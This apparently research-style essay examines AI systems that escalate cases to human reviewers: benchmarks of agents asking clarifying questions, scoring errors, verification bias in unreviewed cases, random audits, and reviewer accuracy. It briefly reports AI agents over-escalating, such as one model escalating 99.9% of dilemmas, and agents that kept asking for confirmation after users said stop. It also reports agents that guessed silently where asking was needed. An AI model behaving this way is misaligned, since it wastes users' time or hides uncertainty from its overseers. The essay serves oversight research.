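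Training can improve this behaviour. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, they added the share of gaps it had found to its score. In a task with four gaps, each one found therefore earns 0.55 points in total, so asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a gap. Ask-F1 and pass rates both rose on tasks the model had not seen. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

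Newer models score much higher. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 has 59.0%. These appear to be pass rates for both kinds of task combined. Opus 4.6 now has 38.3%, up from 24% in the original study, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Still, the best score in the current ranking is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

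Leading models still do much better when the instructions are complete. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully specified programming tasks, Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2%. Their HiL-Bench scores are 57.0% and 62.0%. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the software around the models, so the gap only roughly measures how much poor questions lower scores.

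### Two scoring errors

A badly chosen score can reward an agent for asking about everything or about nothing. Suppose agents face 100 tasks. In 70 of them, the instructions are complete and any agent succeeds. In the other 30, a detail is missing and a guess is right one time in three. Any question an agent asks gets a correct answer.

One agent always asks and another never does. A third asks a question on 24 of the 30 incomplete tasks and, needlessly, on 6 of the complete ones. It guesses on the remaining 6 incomplete tasks and gets 2 right.

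| | Always asks | Never asks | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong results | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Score if every escalation counts as safe | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Score if only tasks finished without help count | 0% | 80% | 66% |
| Ask-F1 | 46% | 0% | 80% |
| Cost at $5 a question and $20 a mistake | $500 | $400 | $230 |
| Cost at $5 a question and $250 a mistake | $500 | $5,000 | $1,150 |

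A test that counts every escalation as safe ranks the first agent highest, even though it interrupts a person on every task. Some real models escalate almost as often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested models on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and Llama 3.3 70B escalated 99.9% of them when it had no hint. It would score at least 99.9% on such a test even if it could not tell hard cases from easy ones.

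A test that counts only finished tasks ranks the second agent first, even though 20 of its results are wrong. Trinh and colleagues criticize the usual programming benchmarks for this, since they supply complete instructions and give credit only for correct results. An agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that would have asked.

HiL-Bench's pass rate has a mild form of the first error. Useful questions raise it but needless ones don't directly lower it, so a model could move up the ranking by asking many more questions. The ranking gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how much of the recent progress comes from better-targeted questions.

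Ask-F1 avoids both errors, but it fixes how much a needless question counts relative to a missed gap. If each useful question resolves one gap, the two lower the score equally. In the example, the selective agent gets the higher Ask-F1 however bad a mistake is, even though the agent that always asks is the better choice once a mistake is more than 17.5 times as bad as a question. It would be better to report the number of questions and the number of mistakes separately, so that each user could decide how much weight to give each.

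### What a simulated human leaves out

HiL-Bench's simulated human has every answer and replies at once, however many questions the agent asks. It is less helpful than a colleague in other ways, because it rejects broad questions that a person might try to answer and resolves at most one gap per question. It also rejects some valid questions, having recognised 91% of them in a comparison with human judgements. The fixed replies make the scores repeatable, but they don't show how an agent would fare with a real person who is busy, mistaken or annoyed.

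Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make a similar assumption about human answers in *Fail Fast, or Ask*. They had models hand over their riskiest mathematics problems to an imaginary expert, using the length of the model's reasoning as a sign of doubt. When Qwen3 235B handed over 7.5% of 500 hard problems, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to 1%. The same signal did not work for OpenAI's o3.

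The expert in this study answers instantly and perfectly, but Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that a real expert's error rate on the difficult problems would be critical. If experts got a quarter of the escalated problems wrong, the total error would be 0.925 × 1% + 0.075 × 25%, or 2.8%, which is the same as the model's error rate with no help.

Delay could matter just as much. Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per programming task on HiL-Bench. If a person took ten minutes to answer each one, the agent would spend an average of 47 minutes per task waiting, or would have to continue with a guess.

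An agent could save the person some interruptions by asking everything at the start. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared this with letting the agent keep asking as it worked, using software projects built from scratch for a client with incomplete requirements. For the two models it tested, 30 and 29 tasks succeeded only when the agent finished its questions before coding, while 7 and 3 succeeded only when it could keep asking. Asking everything first would not work well on HiL-Bench, where most gaps are invisible until the agent has explored the code or the database. Agents probably need to ask both before and during the work, and *SWE-Clar*'s results suggest they are poor at fitting late answers into work they already did.

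Real users also get irritated with agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real programming sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a user corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after users had repeatedly told them to stop.

A question might also have helped in many cases. In 27% of episodes the agent misread what the user wanted, and in 44% of those the user had left out something important. The agent made a plausible guess instead, for example by building a page that scrolls endlessly when the user wanted numbered pages. Such guesses account for about 12% of all episodes. The study could count only the wrong guesses that users noticed and complained about in the chat.

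### How often deployed agents ask

Field data from 2026 are conflicting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows it) and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic.

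*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in sessions that programmers had chosen to publish, where users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

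Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's figures surprising. Part of it must come from the mix of tasks, since the 16.4% applies only to the most complex ones. The definitions may differ too. Anthropic had a model read the sessions and classify why the agent stopped, whereas the *SWE-chat* figure appears to count uses of Claude Code's built-in question tool, which would miss questions in ordinary text. The samples are also very different. *SWE-chat* covers early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of its sessions come from that tool's developers.

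Across all the agents in *SWE-chat*, the question tool accounts for 8,601 of nearly two million actions, or one in 232. If each action counts as a case, coverage is above 99.5%. Many of these actions only read or search files, which makes the high coverage less alarming. But agents still settle most of the details themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

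These rates don't show whether the agents ask about the right things. When Anthropic sorted Claude Code's reasons for stopping, the most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, the kind of question that HiL-Bench tests. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

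*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an engineering project in which an agent asked the human in charge 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current state. The largest improvements came after the human pointed the agent to a different part of the system or rejected a limit the agent had claimed. Choosing to stop when offered the option could have ended the project too early.

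To estimate recall in the field, an evaluator would have to find the gaps that agents did not ask about. User complaints are a rough guide at best, because some are about software faults or changes of mind that no question would have prevented.

In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked for clarification at roughly the same rate from January to September 2026, although newer models score much higher on HiL-Bench. Agents may have learned to choose their questions better without asking more of them. Or the skill may depend on HiL-Bench's instructions, which tell the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should ask about whatever it cannot resolve.

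## Errors among the cases nobody reviews

When a system decides a case itself, no person reviews it, so usually nobody finds out whether the decision was right. An escalated case at least gets a reviewer's verdict. An operator that relies on routine records therefore learns a good deal about the cases its system escalated as hard and almost nothing about the rest.

In the invented example, 100 of the 10,000 daily cases are harmful, and the AI escalates 93 of these and keeps 7. Suppose the operator follows up all 3,000 escalated cases and learns which were harmful. It finds 93 harmful cases, of which reviewers caught 83.7, and reports a sensitivity of 90%. The true figure is 83.7%, because the total should include the 7 harmful cases that the AI kept, which nobody knows about. The AI's sensitivity would appear to be 100%, because the only harmful cases on record are those it escalated.

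### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have long called this problem *verification bias*, the distortion caused when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a cut-off, so they have little information about how many men below it have cancer.

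Cronin and Vickers work through a hypothetical study in which 500 patients have a scan. Most of those with abnormal scans then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with disease, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients in the second row represent 400 patients with normal scans. If disease is equally common in the other 360, about 50 of the 400 are diseased, and sensitivity falls to 66.7/116.7, or 57%. Begg and Greenes devised this correction, which assumes that patients who had biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result.

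The correction is unreliable when the definitive test finds few missed cases. With two diseased patients among the 40 instead of five, the corrected sensitivity is 77%, and with one it is 87%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive test, and one missed case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. In simulations of screening studies with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the results were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people who all had it.

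An operator that has checked none of the kept cases cannot apply the correction, because it has nothing to scale up. Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) names a related difficulty in comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. If a judge denies bail, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have failed to return. The known outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges chose to release, and they are not a random sample.

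In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a human officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because the loan was never made.

Missing outcomes are harder to recover in bail data than in scan data. A hospital can biopsy a patient with a normal scan, but no follow-up can show what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges may also act on information that is not in the file, so released and detained defendants with identical files can still differ.

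An automated system can have either problem, depending on what it does with a kept case. If it leaves a post up, someone can still inspect the post later. If it declines a purchase, nobody can discover whether the purchase was fraudulent, as Leitão notes. The operator would have to let some suspicious purchases through to find out.

Without further assumptions, records of this kind give only a range for sensitivity. In the invented example, none, some or all of the 7,000 kept cases could be harmful, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 1.2% to 90%. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows such ranges with data from a randomised trial, in which people decide with AI advice in one group and without it in the other. The trial can show exactly how much better or worse people decide with the advice, but it still gives only a range for an AI that decides alone, as the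 AI does with kept cases.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for getting a single figure. Among cases with the same recorded information, which ones get labels must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. An escalation threshold leaves the cases above it with no chance of review, so ordinary records cannot meet these conditions, no matter how long the operator collects them.

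### Random audits and the rule of three

The most direct remedy is to pick some kept cases at random and have a person judge them. In the example, checking 1% of kept cases means checking 70 a day. One kept case in 1,000 is harmful, so the auditors should find about one harmful case every two weeks.

Most days' audits will therefore find nothing, and the operator needs to know what a run of clean results is worth. If the true rate of harmful cases is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To put an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, the operator looks for the rate at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance of happening:

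(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. Drug-safety specialists use it when a side effect has not appeared in any trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. To conclude that the rate of harmful kept cases is below 0.1%, an operator needs to audit about 3,000 cases and find no errors. At 70 audits a day, that takes 43 days.

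A system needs a true error rate well below 0.1% to pass this test reliably. The invented system's true rate is exactly 0.1%, so 3,000 audited cases would include three harmful ones on average. Finding three instead of none raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 7.8/*n*, or 0.26%, which would allow for 18 harmful kept cases a day instead of 7. Even a system with half the error rate would have a 22% chance of an audit that finds no harmful cases.

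Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, audited software from Google and its sister company Verily that had screened about 600,000 patients for diabetic eye disease. The software analyzes photographs of the retina and refers patients to a clinic if it finds moderate or worse disease or cannot read the image. Roughly once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, the researchers drew about 400 images at random, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. The published sample has 4,537 images.

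The graders found 146 patients with severe disease, and the software had referred all of them. It had failed to refer 3.7% of patients in a broader category that includes swelling near the centre of the retina. By the rule of three, no misses among 146 patients means the true miss rate for severe disease could be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the software has led to the referral of at least 22,200 patients with severe disease. At a 2% miss rate, it would have missed about 450 others.

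The sample included at most 2,916 patients the software would have kept, roughly the number that the rule of three requires for a limit of 0.1%. Collecting them took more than four years, partly because the researchers sampled from all patients, including those the software referred. They also left out images on which the three graders could not agree, and these were probably among the hardest.

Auditors make mistakes too. Laboratories that examine cervical smears have long rescreened slides that a technician passed as normal. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most American laboratories using this method report sensitivities well above 95%, but large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. Rescreening catches only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first screening missed, and none of those with more serious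 abnormalities. If auditors in the invented example caught 30% of the harmful cases they reviewed, they would find one about every seven weeks, and 3,000 clean cases would show only that the rate was below 0.33%.

Renshaw and colleagues recommend measuring the auditors too. In their laboratory in Montreal, a technician took a quick look at each of 51,792 slides before a colleague examined it fully. The laboratory could then use the slides that the full examination found abnormal to calculate what share of abnormal slides the quick look caught. If the quick look catches half of them, the estimated number of errors in the full examination is twice the number that the quick look exposes. This method put the laboratory's sensitivity at 85% in one period and 88% in the next, with individual technicians ranging from 64% to 100%. An operator auditing an AI system could make a similar correction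 by mixing known harmful cases into the sample.

### Waiting for later outcomes

Some errors become known without an audit. A cancer that appears between two screening rounds may show that the system should not have cleared the earlier scan, and a customer may dispute a fraudulent purchase that the system approved. This evidence takes little of reviewers' time, and for cancer it may be more reliable than a second opinion on the original image.

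It can be very slow, though. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit of Poland's cervical screening programme, which looked for normal smears from women who later developed invasive cancer. It found 613 among about three million smears taken from 2010 to 2013. The audit ran from 2018 to 2021, and experts could reassess only 431 of the 613 because laboratories refused or were unable to supply many of the slides. An AI developer might have replaced its model several times in that time.

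Later outcomes are also a weaker check than a definitive test, because some errors never surface. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. The researchers counted the other 74 as healthy if no evidence of a clot emerged later. Checking abnormal results more rigorously than normal ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. The same happens with an AI system if experts examine the cases it escalates, while the cases it keeps count as correct until someone complains.

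### Sending kept cases to reviewers at random

An operator can also add randomly chosen kept cases to the ordinary review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If a reviewer finds harm, the system can stop it, whereas an audit weeks later can only count it. In the example, 70 extra cases a day would give reviewers 2.3% more cases. However, a single busy reviewer is less reliable than a panel, and the verdict has to wait until the reviewer reaches the case. In the system that Saketos and colleagues model, the right answer becomes available only after a case has gone through the queue, so a backlog delays both the decision and the evidence.

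Existing differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace deliberate randomisation. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. Outcomes are known for a larger share of a lenient judge's cases, so an evaluator can see how a stricter algorithm would have done on them. A company whose sites use different escalation thresholds could make a similar comparison if the sites receive similar cases. The site that escalates most would show how often the other sites are wrong on the kinds of cases that it escalates and they don't. It would not show how often the AI is wrong on cases that no site escalates, which include its most confident mistakes.

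### Oversampling cases near the threshold

In a plain random audit, most of the cases reviewed are almost certainly harmless. If mistakes are more common just above the threshold, an operator can audit more cases there and correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each audited case by the number of cases in its group divided by the number audited in that group. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses these weights in its audit plan for clinical AI systems.

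Suppose that 1,000 of the 7,000 kept cases are just above the threshold, and that these include 6 of the 7 harmful ones. Suppose also that the operator divides its 70 daily audits equally between these 1,000 cases and the other 6,000.

| | Just above the threshold | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept cases | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful | 6 | 1 |
| Audited each day | 35 | 35 |
| Weight of each audited case | 28.6 | 171.4 |
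| Harmful cases found per day, on average | 0.21 | 0.0058 |
| Found × weight | 6 | 1 |

The auditors now find a harmful case about every five days instead of every two weeks. Without the weights, the kept cases would look three times as dangerous as they are. The weighted estimate averages the correct 7 a day and is about as precise as one from a plain random audit of 140 cases.

The saving depends on the AI's confidence being a reasonable guide to its mistakes. A single harmful case in the high-confidence group would add almost 6 a day to the estimate from a month's audit. An operator that audited only the cases near the threshold, where it expects to find errors, would miss any errors the model makes with high confidence.

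### Missing human answers in training

The gap also affects learning to defer, which needs reviewers' answers even on the cases the system keeps. Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling in the missing answers with a model of the reviewers' behaviour, but Leitão warns that this is unsound unless the system assigned cases to people at random.

Suppose reviewers receive only blurred scans and get 80% of them right. The model handles the clear scans itself and gets 90% right, but reviewers would get 97% of those right. A developer who assumes reviewers would also get 80% of the clear scans right will conclude that the model is 10 points better than the reviewers, when it is 7 points worse. The system will go on keeping the clear scans from reviewers, so their answers won't reveal the mistake.

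Leitão concludes that a developer cannot use learning to defer to improve a running escalation system or update it later from its own records. This matters in fields such as fraud detection, where criminals change their methods in response to the system.

Other ways of filling in missing answers rely on different assumptions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, draw on cases where human experts reliably agree. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of application, for instance, the method assumes that those applications would have turned out badly. But the experts could all share a prejudice that the data would not reveal. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing answers depends on unverifiable assumptions. Sending reviewers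 a small random share of the cases that the system would normally keep avoids the problem, because it supplies real human answers for those kinds of case.

### Ruling out normal mammograms

Before launch, an operator may have a better source of labels, because people still judge every case. The mammogram simulation by Bernstein and colleagues relied on this. Radiologists had read every image, and a year of follow-up revealed cancers they had missed, so the researchers could tell which cancers radiologists had caught among the images that Mirai cleared.

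They calculate three versions of the *false omission rate*, the share of cleared images that belong to women with cancer. At the looser cut-off, the gross rate is 0.26%, which counts all 223 cancers among the cleared images. The net rate is 0.17%. It counts only the 141 cancers that radiologists had caught, because clearing the images makes no difference to the others.

The adjusted net rate allows for the possibility that radiologists miss fewer cancers when they have fewer images to read and a larger share of those images show cancer. Radiologists had missed 66 cancers among the images that Mirai retained. If they found 30% of these, about 20, the net loss would fall to 121 cancers and the rate to 0.14%.

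A hospital could use the adjusted rate to choose a cut-off at which the number of missed cancers does not rise. That cut-off depends heavily on how much radiologists improve. The table uses Bernstein and colleagues' results for a series of cut-offs.

| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find among retained images | Largest share of images Mirai could clear with no net increase in missed cancers |
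|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 53% |

If radiologists did not improve, clearing even 10% of the images would miss two cancers. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the true improvement is unknown, and they propose measuring it by having radiologists read images with and without the software at different cut-offs. Their labels also have gaps, because they excluded examinations without a full year of follow-up and could not count cancers diagnosed later than that.

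This source of evidence ends when the system goes live, because radiologists then stop reading the cleared images. A silent trial, in which the software runs in the background while staff still read everything, can update the evidence, but it also ends when the system goes live. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that tests on past cases cannot replace continued monitoring of errors among the cases a system accepts. If monitoring reveals a problem, the paper recommends recalibrating the system or returning every case to human review.

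### Whether audits cancel the saving

Audits use up some of the labour that the system was meant to save. In the invented example, the AI saves people 7,000 one-minute reviews a day, or about 117 hours. If one person spends a minute on each of 70 audited cases, the audit takes 1% of that time. A more careful audit, in which three people each spend four minutes on every case, takes 14 hours a day, or 12% of the saving.

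The operator does not need to continue at that rate indefinitely. Auditing 3,000 cases this carefully takes 600 hours, about as much time as the system saves in five days. Repeating the audit every quarter, to catch changes in the model or the cases, would use about 6% of the time saved. The required number of audited cases stays at about 3,000 whether the system keeps 7,000 cases a day or 7 million, so for a very large system the audit would use a negligible share of the time saved.

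The objection is much stronger for small operators and rare harms. A clinic whose system handles 20 cases a day on its own would need 150 days to collect 3,000, even if it audited every one, and the system would save no work during that time. Showing that the error rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 cases with no errors. Brant and colleagues call their audit costly even though they had Google's resources.

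Small clinics could pool their audits, but a good average might hide one clinic where the system performs badly. A clinic that can audit only 300 of its kept cases, and finds no errors, can say with 95% confidence that the error rate on its kept cases is below 1%, a limit ten times the rate in the invented example.

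## How selection changes the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer's accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases does not carry over to escalated ones, which are usually harder and more often harmful. Knowing that the AI escalated a case may change how a reviewer judges it. Reviewers also tire during a shift and can get out of practice over months. Some of these changes lower sensitivity and others raise it.

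### Cases that are hard for people and machines alike

A blurred image is hard for both software and people to read. If both tend to fail on the same cases, reviewers will do worse on the cases they receive than on the rest.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured this overlap with photographs from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether a photograph contained an animal. On ordinary photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. The researchers set the system to escalate 1% of photographs and showed 80 of the escalated ones to 198 people recruited online. With no information about the AI, these participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

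That drop overstates the effect because the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the AI was wrong on exactly half. But the overlap also appears within the 80. When participants did not see the AI's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI got right and only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

Cases that are hard for a model are not always hard for people. In the ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues, doctors were more accurate than the model on the images where its confidence was low. How hard the escalated cases are for people also depends on how the system selects them. In the mammogram data that Bernstein and colleagues used, radiologists had caught 90% of the cancers among the images that Mirai would have sent them at the looser cut-off, but only 63% of the cancers among the images it would have cleared. Mirai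 ranks images by risk, so it would have sent radiologists the obvious cancers along with the doubtful images. Their sensitivity on the escalated images would have been higher than their overall 83%, even if they read each image as before.

The effect is the opposite when the system also decides the obvious harmful cases. Suppose that 60 of the 100 harmful posts in the invented example are blatant and people catch 97% of them, while the other 40 are subtle and people catch 67%. Reviewers who read everything would catch 85 of the 100. If the AI removes the blatant posts and escalates the subtle ones, the reviewers' sensitivity falls from 85% to 67%, even though they read just as carefully.

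### Rare and common targets

Escalation also changes prevalence, which rises from 1% to 3.1% in the invented example. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the *low-prevalence effect*. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The same effect appeared in later experiments with baggage images, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

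In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that cancer prevalence stayed at about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half the images showed cancer. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed at work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

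*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared the original readings of 758 Swedish mammograms with new readings by three radiologists. Half the women had cancer, but the new readers did not know the proportion.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, at work (about 1% cancer) | 30% | 20% |
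| Evans and colleagues, test session (50% cancer) | 12% | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, test session (50% cancer) | 19% | 33% |

Neither comparison isolates the effect of prevalence, because the test sessions took place outside normal work and no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have worked against their result. In the Swedish study, the new readers also lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original readers had.

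Escalation makes harmful cases more common among those reviewers see, so reviewers should miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect this shift when AI systems sort mammograms by risk. False alarms increase because higher prevalence makes people readier to say "yes" without making them better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that prevalence changed how much evidence people required and how long they searched before giving up, but not their ability to distinguish targets. Higher prevalence may therefore also increase the time per case.

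The experiments compare far more extreme mixes than 1% and 3.1%, but they allow a rough estimate. An ideal reviewer multiplies the odds of harm before looking at a case by the strength of the evidence in it, so the factor by which the odds change is what matters. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, while going from 1% to 3.1% multiplies them by 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, the second change is a quarter of the first:

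ln 3.2 / ln 99 ≈ 0.25

If reviewers' error rates changed by a quarter as much, proportionally, as Evans and colleagues found, the miss rate would fall from 30% to about 25.5% and the false-alarm rate would rise from 20% to about 22%. With 3,000 escalated cases a day, reviewers would catch about 4 more harmful cases and raise about 50 more false alarms.

Even this may be too generous, because Evans and colleagues judged that a rise in prevalence from 0.3% to 1%, also about threefold, was unlikely to change radiologists' behaviour. A higher overall prevalence also does little to help reviewers catch unusual kinds of harm. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed data from an airport-security game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological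 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If escalation triples the frequency of some kind of harm from one case in 3,000 to one in 1,000, its frequency is still below the 0.15% threshold.

The direction of the effect can also depend on whether people learn if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked 60 people to judge whether coloured dots were blue, and after 200 dots cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. When people received feedback after each answer, they became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, but the same people became more willing when they received no feedback. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback noticed they were saying "blue" less often and corrected for it.

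Lyu and colleagues tested only a fall in prevalence. If the same reversal happens when prevalence rises, reviewers who get no feedback might flag fewer doubtful cases after escalation begins. In a second experiment, which used shapes, the reversal did not appear when people had done the feedback round first, so experts who trained with feedback may be less prone to it.

Some researchers doubt that the low-prevalence effect matters so much in practice. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people can correct if they get the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

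### Telling reviewers that the AI escalated

Simulations of escalation usually reuse people's past answers, assuming that people would answer the same way if the AI had sent them the case. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the message that came with each photograph. Every participant saw 20 of the 80 photographs with no message, 20 with the AI's answer, 20 with a note that the AI had escalated the photograph, and 20 with both.

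People were most accurate when shown only the note, getting 61.9% correct compared with 58.4% when shown no message. The researchers suspect that people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Seeing the AI's answer made them less accurate, with 57.8% correct compared with 60.2% when they did not see it.

Seeing only the AI's answer lowered participants' overall accuracy, even though the answer was right half the time, because it changed more of their judgements when it was wrong. On photographs the AI got right, seeing its answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. On those it got wrong, accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Participants already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so its answer could change few of their judgements there. They were also more likely to follow it when they were unsure. Bondi and colleagues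 caution that the pattern may not hold for other tasks or for experts.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result from a study of 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of these. Each has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

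Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI showed 125 clinicians its scores for all three conditions, including the wrong scores. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong scores and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld some correct scores, about 11% of all those withheld. The results below cover only the conditions on which the AI would withhold its score, so all three rows concern the same kind of decision.

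| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The 7-point difference in overall accuracy between no AI and withheld scores could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. If reviewers in the invented example became 11 points less sensitive, they would miss about 10 more harmful cases a day.

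Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Before seeing any cases with withheld scores, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition in such cases, but Jabbour and colleagues cannot be sure that everyone fully understood. The displayed scores may also have drawn clinicians' attention to those conditions and away from the rest. This shift in attention could not have happened in the wildlife experiment, where reviewers had only one question to answer about each photograph.

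The order of the cases could also explain the increase in missed treatments. The patients without AI always came first, so clinicians who grew tired or hurried would have missed more treatments later, whatever the AI displayed. Order alone does not easily explain why the increase was 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and only 2 points among the 78 who had. However, the study was too small to test subgroups properly, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

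Despite these doubts, both experiments show that the wording on the screen can change a reviewer's accuracy by several points, so an evaluator needs to test reviewers with the screen they will actually use. An evaluator also can't always hide the AI's answer. When a programming agent asks permission to run a command, the command is its answer, so the reviewer has to see it.

### Tired reviewers

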